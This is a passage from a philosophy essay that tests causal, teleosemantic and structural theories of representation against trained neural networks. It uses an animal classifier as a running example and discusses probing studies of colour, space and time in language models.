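The main objection, also from Fodor, is that the student might equally well have learned "dog or fox in the distance". If such a fox had appeared just before the end of training, it would have activated the state. In the picture example, "horse" and "horse or cow at night" apply to the same 400 training pictures, so both labels are 100% accurate and score 0.98 bits. The statistics of the learning period therefore give no reason to prefer either. The theory can't appeal to the teacher's intention to teach "dog", because it was meant to explain content without relying on anyone's intentions.

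Critics also complain that learning has no clear end, though this is less of a problem for networks whose weights stay fixed after training. Another of Cummins's objections, that learners often never become perfect, is more serious for these networks. A classifier that still gets some of its training pictures wrong may contain no state that ever met the standard of certainty.

Training involves more than showing pictures, because the loss penalises some outputs and not others. Dretske later proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, which is another way to allow for misrepresentation.

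### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor looked for an answer in how a state's causes relate to one another. On his theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia sets it out, a state S means "horse" if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that horses cause S.
2. If anything else causes S, it does so only because horses do, while horses would cause S even if the other thing did not.
3. This dependence holds at a given moment and does not merely reflect which connection came first.

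The last condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a trained dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation does not mean "food".

On this idea, cows at night activate the classifier's state only because they look like horses in the dark. If horses did not activate it, the cows would not either. The reverse is false, because horses would still activate the state if the classifier learned to tell such cows from horses. So the state means "horse", and its activation by a cow is a mistake.

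Cummins objects that the result depends on how we imagine breaking each connection. His example involves mice and shrews, but it carries over to horses and cows. Both animals reach the state by way of a horse-like look, so there are at least three changes to consider:

| Change | Do horses still activate the state? | Do cows at night? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the horse-like look from activating the state | No | No |
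| Change how horses look | No | Yes |
| Make the classifier tell cows at night from horses | Yes | No |

To get the asymmetry, Fodor has to break the horse connection with the change in the top row and the cow connection with the change in the bottom row. If we instead break the horse connection by changing how horses look, cows still activate the state and the asymmetry is gone. Cummins admits he has no decisive argument against using different rules for the two connections, but he doubts that a definition this contrived can explain why the state means "horse".

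Researchers could make changes like these to a real network by editing its weights, altering the pictures or training it further. They would learn what each change does, but not which change should be used to settle the state's content.

The theory also has trouble with causes that bypass the senses. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa point out that an electrode could cause a brain state whether or not dogs can cause it. A researcher can likewise activate a network's state directly, even if horses have never activated it. These causes do not depend on horses, so the second condition fails. Fodor's defenders could count only causes that arrive through the input, but they would need a reason for the restriction that does not already assume what the state means.

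Even then, the distance problem returns. Suppose all horses produced the same pattern of pixels. If that pattern stopped activating the state, horses would stop activating it too, but if horses changed their appearance, the pattern would still activate it. The horse connection therefore depends on the pixel connection and not the other way round, so by Fodor's conditions the state means the pattern. In reality, horses produce many different patterns, so there may be no single connection on which all the others depend, and the state would then have no content.

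Robert Rupert's "best test" theory avoids some of these difficulties by allowing only natural kinds, such as horses and cows, as candidates. On this theory, a state means whichever kind activates it most reliably. If 150 of the 550 other pictures show cows in daylight, cows activate the state in 50 of 200 cases and horses in all 400, so the state means "horse". This is the answer we want, but the theory gives it largely because "horse or cow at night" is not a natural kind and was never a candidate. The theory does not apply to states that might stand for saddles or for the truth of a sentence.

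### Signals and relays

These proposals are all ways to choose between possible contents. William Ramsey objects that a state may respond reliably to something without representing anything. In *The receptor notion and its problems* (2007), he argues that the idea of a "receptor" or "detector" representation is not useful in cognitive science. *Representation Re-construed* reports that his examples include the firing pin of a gun. The pin's movement depends reliably on whether someone has pulled the trigger, so on the receptor view it represents the trigger's position. Rusting iron would likewise represent the presence of water and oxygen.

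If someone pulls the trigger half the time and the gun never fails, the firing pin carries one full bit about the trigger, the most a two-valued state can carry. Yet the pin seems only to relay a cause from one part of the gun to another. A state in the middle of a classifier might likewise only pass on the effects of the pixels to the output. Showing that the output depends on the state does not answer the objection, since jamming the pin also stops the gun from firing.

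In *Demands on a representational theory*, an earlier chapter of the same book, Ramsey uses a compass to distinguish a state's content from its role. The needle gets its content from its dependence on magnetic north, but it serves as a representation by informing someone about directions. A theory of inner representations cannot assume a person inside the system who reads its states, so it must explain in some other way how a state does this job. Ramsey thinks that Dretske asks the right question but that his answer leaves nothing distinctively representational.

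He also warns that, on the receptor view, even a purely mechanical account of the mind would involve representations, because it would include inner states that respond to particular inputs. Saying that a network represents things would then be hardly more informative than saying so in the loose sense of the word.

Others think some detectors do represent. *Representation Re-construed* accepts that the firing-pin and rust examples are absurd, but questions whether Ramsey's account of what cognitive scientists mean by a receptor is charitable. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* describes a receptor as something "set up to be set off by a stimulus". This excludes rust, which isn't set up to respond to anything, but it doesn't exclude a firing pin, which is set up to respond to a trigger. The paper adds that the signals of an organism's receptors have the job of coordinating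 its behavior with its surroundings. That is closer to what Ramsey asks for, though it relies on the notion of a job. The dispute continues, and Artiga (2026) describes "liberal" philosophers who accept detectors as genuine representations and many others who set stricter criteria.

Dretske's summary of his theory contains a partial reply. He says that a system that only passed along all the information it received would not recognise anything. To recognise a letter A, a computer has to discard information about the letter's size, colour and orientation, so that many different inputs produce the same inner state. The classifier also discards details if the same state occurs for horses of every colour and at any distance. This distinguishes it from the firing pin, but may not be enough to make its state a representation, since a lock that opens for any copy of its key, scratched or clean,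 discards details too.

### Information as one ingredient

Ramsey's objection is compatible with information playing a role in representation. A commenter on the blog post *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation* reads him as arguing that indication alone is not sufficient for representation, which leaves open that it may be necessary. Some dependence does seem important in a case like the classifier's, because if the state had never depended on horses, during training or afterwards, it would be hard to see what connected it with horses rather than giraffes.

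Requiring every state to carry information about what it represents would be too strong, since a state can represent Santa Claus but no state carries information that he is present. Angela Mendelovici, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, adds that a state could be wrong every time. For example, someone might represent objects as intrinsically heavy, and so wrongly expect a heavy object to be just as hard to lift on the moon. Nothing is intrinsically heavy, so the state could not have got its content by carrying information about intrinsically heavy things. Defenders of causal theories often reply that they are offering only one way for a state to get its content.

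Information is therefore more useful for suggesting what a state might represent than for choosing between the candidates. The classifier's state carries 0.74 bits about horses, which is a good reason to consider "horse" as its content. The 0.99 bits for "horse or cow at night" give little reason to prefer that label, because a label chosen to match when the state fires would have reached the maximum whatever the state represented.

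## Function acquired in training as the basis of representation

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping is its function. A stopped heart still has that function and is failing to perform it, whereas a stone that pumps no blood is not failing at anything. Teleosemantics applies this idea to representation by holding that a state represents what it has the function of representing, and misrepresents when it fails at that function. If the state in the animal classifier has the function of responding to horses, its response to the cow in the farmer's field was a failure, even if every cow at night produces the same response.

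Information alone cannot supply a standard that a state could fail to meet, because any label that matches the state's firing gets the top score. A state can often fail to perform its function, but something other than a person's intention has to give it that function.

### Where functions come from

Most defenders of teleosemantics explain functions by their history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives an early formula from the philosopher Larry Wright: Z is the function of X if X results in Z, and X is there because it results in Z. For example, pumping is the function of hearts because hearts pump and are there because they do. The formula counts too many effects as functions, as Wright later conceded. If a man grips a live electric pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip is there because it conducts electricity, but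 conducting electricity is not its function.

Later versions therefore require a process of selection. The heart's pumping and thumping have always occurred together, but only pumping helped ancestral animals survive, so only pumping explains why animals have hearts today. Functions can also be lost, as when penguins' wings evolved into flippers, which are not defective for failing to produce flight. For this reason, some philosophers count only recent selection.

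Evolution cannot have given an animal a separate state for everything it learns to recognise. Ruth Millikan argues that the states a learning mechanism produces derive their functions from the mechanism's own. Shea illustrates this in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) with a baby, Zeb, who learns the face of his father, Abe. If the mechanism evolved to track individuals by their faces, Zeb's new state has the function of tracking Abe.

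Shea doubts that this works for more general kinds of learning. Someone who learns to recognise a loon's song might have learned to track loons, one particular loon or just a pattern of sound. If the learning mechanism evolved only to find patterns, its function doesn't determine which of these the person learned to track. Neural network training is at least as general, since much the same procedure produces image classifiers and language models. If states in a trained network have specific functions, those functions must come from what happened during its training.

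### The bee, the frog and the pellet

Millikan starts from whatever uses a state, which she calls its consumer. A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and other bees respond by flying a certain distance in a certain direction. To find out what a dance means, we ask what had to be true on the past occasions when this response helped bees survive and reproduce. In Shea's example, two seconds of waggling straight up might mean that there is nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun. The bees only have to react to the dance in a way that works when there is nectar at that place, and need not interpret it.

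This approach avoids Dretske's requirement of certainty during a learning period. Beavers dive when another beaver slaps its tail on the water. The slap can mean danger even if many slaps are false alarms, as long as the occasions of real danger explain why beavers still respond to it.

A frog flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In a pond this gets it flies, but in a laboratory it might get a pellet. Whether the frog has made a mistake about the pellet depends on whether its visual state means "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing", and it is hard to say which.

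Jerry Fodor argued that evolution cannot settle whether a frog's internal state represents flies or small, dark, moving things. If all the small, dark, moving things around ancestral frogs were flies, snapping at such things was exactly as useful as snapping at flies. The usual reply is that selection depends on which property causes an animal to survive, even when two properties always occur together. For example, a heart thumps whenever it pumps blood, but only the pumping helps the animal survive.

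That reply is correct but incomplete, because several properties can help at different steps. Karen Neander's example is a gene that changes the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin. The new shape helps the antelope take up more oxygen, which lets it climb higher, where it finds better pasture and so becomes healthier. Each step helped to preserve the gene. Similarly, the frog's response to small, dark, moving things helped it catch them, and their nutrients kept it alive.

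Millikan argues that the frog's state means that there is food where it snaps, because snapping helped ancestral frogs only when food was there. The frog is therefore wrong about the pellet. Critics reply that this reasoning makes the state's meaning too specific. Snapping also failed to help when the fly was infected or a crow was standing nearby, so perhaps the state means "uninfected food with no crow nearby".

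Neander looks instead at what produces the state. Evolution can favour a visual system only for responses it is able to make, and the frog's eyes and brain cannot detect nutrients. On her account, the state therefore means something like "small, dark, moving thing", and the frog is right about the pellet. Frogs can still make mistakes, as when those with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

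Neander's approach also offers an answer to the distance problem. The frog's visual system responds to light as a means of responding to the moving thing, not the other way round, so the content is the moving thing.

Paul Pietroski tested Millikan's theory with imaginary animals called kimus. A mutation gives some kimus a brain state that red things produce, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to see the rising sun. The mutation spreads only because the climb keeps them away from snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state therefore means that there are fewer snorfs in that direction. Yet a kimu might never have seen a snorf, and it would walk into a group of them to reach a red flag. Pietroski finds it far more natural to say that the kimus see something red.

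Millikan accepts the result, and Shea reaches a similar one for kimus that are simple enough. Shea thinks intuitions about such cases deserve little weight, and accepts that a frog's state may not distinguish "flying insect" from "flying nutritious object". This seems reasonable for a frog, but Millikan and Neander have a larger disagreement, about whether the frog was wrong about the pellet at all.

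Suppose one state of an image classifier responds only to green pasture, and training strengthened it because most training pictures of pasture also showed horses. On Millikan's account the state means "horse", so it is wrong whenever it responds to an empty pasture. On Neander's it means something like "green pasture", so it is right in those cases. Millikan's account explains why the state was useful in training, while Neander's better describes what the earlier layers can distinguish. Neander's will probably be more helpful to a researcher predicting how the classifier will behave on pictures of a new field.

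### Shea's task functions

Shea's own theory does not require an identifiable consumer. In brains, many areas affect one another, and it is often hard to find one part that turns a set of representations into behaviour. Networks pose a similar difficulty, because the layer after the classifier's horse state uses that state but outputs only more activations, and the loss applies only to the final output.

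Shea therefore starts with what the whole system achieves. A task function is an outcome that meets two conditions. First, the system produces it robustly, meaning from a range of starting points and despite disturbances. Second, either someone designed the system to produce it, or past occurrences of the outcome helped to make the system behave this way now, through natural selection, learning from feedback or keeping an organism alive.

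On this view, a state's content comes from its part in explaining how the system performs its task function. The state may correlate with something outside the system, or the relations among several states may match relations among outside things. The system's success must depend on that correlation or match.

Shea illustrates the theory with a simple machine that drives back and forth along a line and stops at a charger. One internal quantity, r, tracks the machine's position, and another, t, is fixed at the position of the charger. The machine computes

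δ = t − r

and sets the speed of its wheels according to δ, stopping when δ is zero. Suppose the charger is at position 10. From position 4, δ is 6 and the machine drives forward. From position 13, δ is −3 and it backs up. Either way, it stops at 10. Now suppose that a fault makes r read 2 too high. The machine stops when r reads 10, at position 8, and its battery runs down.

The machine reaches the charger from many starting points because r normally correlates with position, so on Shea's theory r represents position. The faulty reading misrepresents the machine's position, which explains the failure. Reaching the charger counts as success because of the machine's history. In one version of the example, t changes at random until the machine finds the charger, and recharging then fixes t at that value.

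Shea also uses the theory to answer Ramsey's example of the firing pin. Calling the pin a representation adds nothing to a description of how the trigger moves the pin and the pin ignites the cartridge. But a description of the machine that mentions position shows what many different movements have in common. Robustness comes in degrees, though, so there may be no sharp line between this machine and a lock that opens for both scratched and clean copies of its key.

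The classifier seems to satisfy both conditions. It outputs "horse" for horses of many colours, at many distances and in many kinds of light, and it does so because of feedback during training. Harding notes that task functions are easier to identify in trained networks than in animals, because developers write down the measure of success.

Shea sets aside functions that come from a designer's intentions, because they cannot explain where representation comes from in the first place. Developers choose the loss used to train a network, but people also choose the feedback in many psychology experiments. Shea describes volunteers who learn to press one key for one image and a different key for another, earning points they can exchange for money. The experimenter invented the rule, but the volunteers' habits developed because of the feedback they received. If that is enough to give their habits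 a function, the developers' choice of a loss does not prevent training from doing the same for a network.

Rupert (2021), in a reply also titled *Representation in Cognitive Science*, objects that psychologists use representations to explain much behaviour that is neither a success nor a failure. For example, after seeing the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it, people asked to name pieces of furniture are more likely to write "lamp". Psychologists may well use representations to explain this, though writing "lamp" isn't a success or failure at anything. The objection has less force for a classifier doing the job it was trained for than for behaviour a network wasn't trained to produce, where the loss gives no direct standard of success.

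### Does lowering a loss count as selection?

The most common method of training a network is gradient descent. After each batch of pictures, the training program changes every weight w by the rule

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss would change if w increased slightly, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If a larger w would lower the loss, the program increases w. Otherwise it decreases w or leaves it alone.

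Unlike natural selection, gradient descent gradually changes a single network, and the training program calculates which changes would help before making them. There are no rival networks of which only the best are copied, so gradient descent is not selection if selection requires competing variants that reproduce.

The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a proposal by Justin Garson that selection can consist in keeping some things and not others, without any copying. The strengthening of some connections in a brain might then count as selection. Shea includes learning from feedback as a source of function, whether or not it resembles natural selection. The theory requires that the network now behave as it does because of the effects of its earlier behaviour. Gradient descent meets that condition because the program calculates each change from the loss on pictures the network has just processed.

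It is less clear what the functions belong to. The loss measures only the final output, but each weight gets its own correction. For a weight w that feeds into an activation h and affects the output only through it, the correction depends on

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂h × ∂h/∂w

The first factor on the right shows whether a stronger activation would have raised or lowered the loss. If a stronger h would have lowered the loss on a picture of a horse, the program adjusts the weights so that h will be stronger for similar pictures. Training therefore adjusts individual parts, but only according to how each part affected the final answer, given what the other parts were doing. The program never checks whether h matches the presence of a horse.

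Suppose state A fires for horses and for cows at night, while state B fires only for cows at night. If later layers calculate the score for "horse" as A − B, the score is right for both animals. A's response to cows does no harm, so there is no training pressure to remove it. A does what the calculation requires, although someone who looked only at A might call it a horse state that makes mistakes.

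Activations that no later layer uses do not affect the loss, so they may have no function, like the heart's thumping, however much information they carry. Other states may be useful by luck, because a weight's random starting value happened to work well and training left it almost unchanged. A similar problem arises in biology for traits that no longer vary in a population. Some biologists say that such a trait keeps its function as long as selection would remove harmful mutations or the trait stays useful. Defenders of teleosemantics could extend this answer to lucky weights, but their account would then depend partly on what would have happened.

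Harding points to further complications. Many networks go through several stages of training with different losses, so a state may acquire one function early and another later. Language models can also pick up a new task from examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights, and it is unclear whether this counts as the right kind of learning. Developers and users also select among whole models, soon abandoning the less successful ones.

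### Cows that training did and did not penalise

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* is an online dialogue about a state that represents horses but also fires for cows at night. The two speakers propose that researchers ask what a state was optimised for, not just what it does. They suggest examining the pressures during training to find out which states represent what, especially where a state is sometimes wrong. One speaker adds that this may not be the best solution but at least addresses misrepresentation.

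The proposal works well if the training pictures include cows at night. In the earlier set of 1,000 pictures, the state fires for all 400 horses and all 50 cows at night. Suppose its firing raises the probability p of the correct answer from 0.5 to 0.9 for each horse, but lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1 for each cow at night. The loss is −log p, so the firing lowers the total loss by about 235 on the horses (about 0.59 each) and raises it by about 80 on the cows (about 1.61 each).

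If training does not produce a better state, it keeps this one because of its effect on the pictures of horses, and despite its effect on the pictures of cows. "Horse or cow at night" had the highest information score, but it poorly describes what training kept the state for. In this case, an account based on function counts the 50 responses to cows as errors, which one based on correlation could not do.

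A commenter on the dialogue raises a harder case, in which no one's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, so selection never acted against a brain state that responds to one. Likewise, if a classifier saw no cows at night in training, training never penalised it for responding to them. Dretske's appeal to a learning period faced the same difficulty.

Shea and Millikan both give a partial answer by saying that function depends on what explains past success. The state helped because the pictures showed horses, which is also why people had labelled them "horse". Cows at night contributed nothing to that success, so mentioning them would not improve the explanation. This is a good reason to reject "horse or cow at night" as the content, but not to reject "horse-like outline", because all the horses had such an outline and the network lowered its loss by responding to it. If the outline is the content,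 as Neander's approach suggests, the state was right about the cow in the dark, which is the same problem that the frog's pellet raised.

Other commenters doubt that single states have functions of this kind. One suggests that a network could recognise objects perfectly using states for odd mixtures, such as "horse or night cow or submarine", if it had enough of them in the right arrangement. Another points out that a later part of the network may correct a detector's errors, as B corrected A's. These objections do not refute teleosemantics, but they show that to work out a state's function, researchers need to know what the rest of the network did with the state during training, as well as the state's own responses and the training labels.

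Another commenter rejects the appeal to optimisation altogether and would judge error by the predictions a state supports. The commenter argues that we would call it a mistake to take a comet for a star, even though telling them apart never mattered to anyone's survival. Defenders can answer that learning gives people functions that evolution did not. Still, the example shows that what a state was selected for may differ from what makes it mistaken.

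Someone else in the discussion suggests that a response may be an error because it will later be corrected. Suppose a person sees a cow at night and calls it a horse, a friend points out its horns, and the person's horse state never again responds to a cow at night.

Buckner (2022) argues in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that theories based on the past struggle to give states definite contents while leaving enough room for error. A state that guides a bird's feeding may correlate with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark specks, and learning from rewards is sensitive only to how well each of these predicts a reward. Buckner instead proposes that a state's content is whatever the system tends to track better over time as it learns from failed predictions.

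This account suits animals that keep learning, but the farmer's classifier has fixed weights and never finds out that the animal was a cow. It would be strange for tonight's response to count as an error only if the developers plan to retrain the classifier next month. Shea also objects that almost any behaviour might be useful in some possible future, and that a future benefit cannot explain why a system behaves as it does now.

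### Swampman and the chance-made network

Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" walks, talks and greets Davidson's friends, but he did not evolve or learn anything, so theories that base representation on a system's history imply that his states have no functions and represent nothing. *What really lives in the swamp* describes the objection that Swampman's thoughtful answers to questions seem to be a clear case of representation, even though he has no history of selection.

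Suppose someone fills a new classifier with random weights, and every weight happens to match the corresponding weight in a trained classifier. With a million 16-bit weights, the chance of this is 1 in 2 to the power of 16 million, so it will never happen in practice. Both networks would give the same answer for every picture, and every probe or intervention would have the same result in both. Yet on a purely historical theory, if a picture of a cow activates the horse state in both networks, only the trained network's state is wrong about the cow, because the other network's state did not acquire a function in training.

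By contrast, training still explains the values of the weights in an ordinary copy of the trained network's file, because someone copied them from the original.

Some defenders accept the strange result and argue that our intuitions mislead us. Dretske imagined that a storm in a junkyard assembles a copy of his old car, except that the needle of its fuel gauge doesn't move with the level of petrol. Nothing gave this gauge the job of measuring petrol, so it isn't broken, although we are tempted to say it is. Others compare representation to water. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical makeup would not be water, and something that looks like thinking might likewise not be thinking, because it lacks the necessary history.

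Shea offers a more moderate reply. Contents explain why a system succeeds or fails, and when Swampman is first created, nothing counts as success or failure for him. Shea imagines two monkeys that appear by chance in a swamp. One reaches straight for any grape it sees, while the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right. At first, neither is doing anything wrong. Once reaching for grapes has fed the first monkey and strengthened its habit, a later miss will be a failure. Its states gain content from its own recent history, even though it has no ancestors.

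Landau and Keren take this reply to show that artificial systems can acquire content through learning, without biological evolution. That seems right for trained networks, which have a history of feedback. The reply is less useful for the chance-made network. Its states can begin to acquire functions, as the monkey's did, if its developers train it further. But while its weights stay fixed, no feedback will change it, even if it labels photographs for years. The farmer might keep using it because it works, but then its function seems to come from the farmer's purposes, which the theory was meant to avoid relying on.

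Rosa Cao notes that historical theories also fit poorly with the practice of cognitive scientists, who freely attribute representations to systems without studying their origins. Researchers who study networks often do the same, working with downloaded models whose training data they have never seen. Defenders of historical theories can reply that present behaviour may be good evidence of a past function, just as William Harvey worked out what hearts do without knowing about natural selection. But if the chance-made network existed, its behaviour would be misleading evidence of its past, and anyone who thinks its states represent horses just as well as the trained network's do has reason to reject a purely historical theory.

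### Wu's presupposition argument

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, asks how a physical system first comes to have representations, and argues that several major theories, including teleosemantics, cannot explain this without assuming a system that already represents. Wu has in mind a demanding kind of representation, a state that stands for something, that the system uses in a way that is sensitive to what it stands for, and that can be wrong by the system's own standards.

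Wu grants that natural selection involves no hidden appeal to representation, but sees a problem in how the selected states are used. Teleosemantics applies only where other parts of a system already use a state to guide what the system does. Wu objects that this assumes the kind of organisation whose first appearance we wanted to explain. Wu finds the same assumption in Shea's theory, which gives content only to states with a place in a suitable larger system.

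Whether this is circular depends on how we describe the use. In an untrained classifier, later layers already react to the activations of earlier ones, in a way set by random weights. Training then adjusts both sets of layers until reactions to one state reliably help the classifier label horses correctly. We can describe all this without assuming that a state means anything to the layers that react to it. Shea makes the same point about consumers, which on such theories only react to a state, without interpreting it.

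Wu could reply that such reactions are only statistical processing and that sensitivity to content requires something more. That reply would need a separate argument that the adjusted reactions are not enough for representation. Wu says that teleosemantics may be right about what determines content, and that Millikan does not claim to explain how systems of the right kind first arose. The argument is therefore best read as a reminder that a theory of content may leave open whether a state represents anything at all. Even if a teleosemantic theory is right that a state means "horse" if it means anything, we might still disagree about whether a classifier's layers use that state in a way that makes it a representation.

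## Shared structure as the basis of representation

Structural theories of representation start with a whole set of states and the relations among them, whereas theories based on correlation or function usually start with one state and identify what goes with it. For example, a dot on a street map of Paris looks like any other dot and would mark nothing on a blank sheet. It marks Notre-Dame because of its position among the other dots.

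### What a structural correspondence is

A structural correspondence is a matching between two sets of things under which relations in one set mirror relations in the other. Let f match each dot on the map with a place in Paris. Let R be a relation among dots and S a relation among places. Then f is a structural correspondence for R and S if, for every pair of dots a and b,

R(a, b) holds exactly when S(f(a), f(b)) holds.

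If R is "is to the left of" and S is "is west of", the dot for the Eiffel Tower must be to the left of the dot for Notre-Dame, because the tower is west of the cathedral. Preserving distances is a stricter requirement. On a map with a scale of 1 to 20,000, two dots 20 centimetres apart must represent places 4 kilometres apart, and the same ratio must hold for every other pair.

The relation within a representation and the relation it mirrors in the world can be of different kinds. Many maps use darker brown for higher ground, so the order of shades matches the order of heights. In a neural network, the distance between two activation vectors might correspond to how alike two colours look.

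A correspondence can also be partial. Fifty landmarks on a map of Paris form 1,225 pairs, and misplacing one landmark distorts the spatial relations in at most 49 of them, or 4%. It is still a map of Paris, and we can identify the mistake. Much of the appeal of structural theories is that they treat misrepresentation as a local mismatch within a pattern that mostly fits.

### Why a match is cheap

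Structural correspondences are everywhere, which is a problem for basing representation on shared structure. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, traces this worry at least to M. H. A. Newman's 1928 article on Bertrand Russell's theory of perception.

If correspondence were enough for representation, six activation vectors from the animal classifier, one for each of six photographs, would represent the order of Henry VIII's six marriages. We can pair the vectors with his wives in any order, then say that one vector "precedes" another if Henry married the wife paired with the first before the wife paired with the second. This relation mirrors the order of the marriages perfectly. Each of the 720 possible pairings works equally well, with its own made-up relation, because the method requires only that there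 be six vectors.

An obvious repair is to choose the relation among the states before looking at the target. Distance in activation space is a natural choice. Suppose four cities lie at the corners of a square, and four activation vectors also form a square, numbered 1 to 4 in order around it. There are 24 ways to pair the vectors with the cities. If a pairing preserves distances, vector 1 can go with any of the four cities, but vector 3 must go with the city opposite that one. Vector 2 can go with either remaining city, and vector 4 goes with the last. Only 4 × 2 = 8 pairings therefore preserve distances. Fixing the relation rules out the other 16, but vector 1 could still stand for any of the cities.

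If the arrangement of the four cities is irregular enough that all six distances between them differ, at most one pairing of vectors with cities preserves those distances. Even then, the shape alone does not determine that the vectors represent these cities, because four villages or four freckles in the same arrangement would match them equally well.

*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023) examines the pairing problem in real data by comparing how people and the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge the similarity of 93 colours. An algorithm searched for the best pairing using the similarities alone, without assuming that the people's red goes with the model's red. The study reports correspondences between people and language models. But the algorithm could not align the judgements of people with typical colour vision to either of two simple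 systems of colour coordinates, although the similarities correlated reasonably well. So two sets of similarities can correlate well when the colours are already paired by label, even if the similarities alone are not enough to recover that pairing.

### Exploiting the match

Most structural theorists therefore add that the system must exploit the correspondence. According to Williams, this means that processing in the system must respond to the relation among the states, and that the system must succeed at its tasks because that relation mirrors the one outside the system.

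Each requirement rules out some matches. In an example Williams borrows from Shea, neurons probably differ slightly in hue, and under some pairing the order of their hues will mirror something in the animal's surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to the hues. The same goes for Henry's wives, since no later layer of the classifier responds to the relation we made up. If a frog's brain did respond to distances between patterns of its neural activity, and these happened to match the distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy, the asteroids still wouldn't help explain why the frog catches flies.

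The usual example of an exploited correspondence comes from the hippocampus, a part of the brain that rats use to navigate. It contains place cells, each most active when the rat is in a particular part of a familiar space. Cells for adjacent places have strong excitatory connections and tend to fire together, so the connections among cells mirror nearness among places. In several models of route planning, the network can also run "offline", when it is not tracking the rat's current location, and the brain then uses these connections to find the shortest route to a goal.

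If those models are right, the theory gives a sensible account of error. Suppose an experimenter puts up a wall between two places whose cells are strongly connected. The rat plans a route straight through the wall and has to turn back. The connection guided the rat well on earlier trips because the places were next to each other with nothing in between, but now it misrepresents them.

How a rat uses its place cells also helps determine which cell represents which corner of a square box. When there is food in one corner, eight pairings of four place cells with the four corners preserve distances, but only one explains why the rat ends up at the food. That pairing explains it because each cell fires in the corner it is paired with and the rat's plan ends in steps toward a real place. Correlation and action determine the pairing, and structure then explains how the rat can work out a route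 it has never taken. The structural theory is therefore more compatible with the others than it first appears, and Shea's theory allows both kinds of relation.

### Colours, places and dates

Researchers have found many correspondences between the internal states of language models and the world. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) studied colour in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three models trained only on text. They used a survey in which 51 speakers of American English named 330 colour samples. Each sample has a position in CIELAB, a three-coordinate system in which distance roughly matches how different two colours look. For each of the 18 most common colour terms, the team averaged the positions of the samples people had given that name. To compare the models with these positions, they averaged each model's activation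 vectors for each term over 366 simple sentences about coloured objects.

They then measured how similar each pair of terms was in the model and in colour space, and checked whether the two sets of similarities ranked the pairs in the same order. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The best layer of BERT reached 0.24, which means that about 62% of comparisons between pairs had the same result in both, compared with 50% by chance. The match was weak, and it was weaker still in smaller versions of BERT.

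A second test gave a much higher figure. Linear probes predicted the colour coordinates from BERT's vectors, and the share of variation they explained was 0.76 higher than in a control with shuffled colours. But most of what the probe could read from BERT was also available from simple counts of which words tend to occur near each colour term, which scored between 0.70 and 0.72 on the same test and up to 0.17 on Kendall's τ.

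Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map from Llama-2, a family of pretrained language models. They ran place names through the models and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They did the same with dates, using historical figures, works of art and entertainment, and newspaper headlines. The table gives the results for the largest model on names that the probes had not seen. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain.

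| Names | Number | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures, by year of death | 37,539 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books, by release date | 31,321 | 0.885 |
| News headlines, by publication date | 28,389 | 0.746 |

Fitting a probe partly resembles the trick involving Henry's wives, because the researcher searches for a relation among the states that fits the target. But the researcher then tests the probe on new names without changing its weights, so a relation that merely fitted the old names would fail.

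Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised the concern that the model might only register which country a place is in. A probe could then attach the right coordinates to each country, and the geography would be in the probe rather than the model. They tested this by leaving out one country at a time when fitting the probe. They measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to the true location than the place's own prediction was, so guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself has learned the layout, and they say it might use groupings that cross national borders.

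"Language Models Represent Space and Time" reports single neurons that tracked place or date. In the smallest Llama-2 model, Gurnee and Tegmark set one date-tracking neuron to a series of fixed values while the model completed a sentence saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19". Changing the value changed the decade the model predicted. The prediction therefore depends on that neuron, but this does not show that the model uses a whole timeline.

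Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) later extended these results in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*. They probed for the positions of objects in made-up scenes, intervened on the states they found, and concluded that the models use those states. Other researchers have asked where the geometry comes from, and their answers make the results harder to interpret.

### Two rival explanations

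Williams points out that a model's states can match some structure in the world without representing it. The match may be a coincidence, or the states may also match something else that happens to have the same structure, and that second match may be what explains the model's behaviour.

Coincidence looks unlikely in these studies. When Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours, the correlations were no longer significant, and Gurnee and Tegmark's probes worked on thousands of new names. A more serious alternative explanation is that the vectors reflect only the statistics of the text the language model learned from. If "turquoise" and "navy" appear in similar contexts, their vectors may be close for that reason alone.

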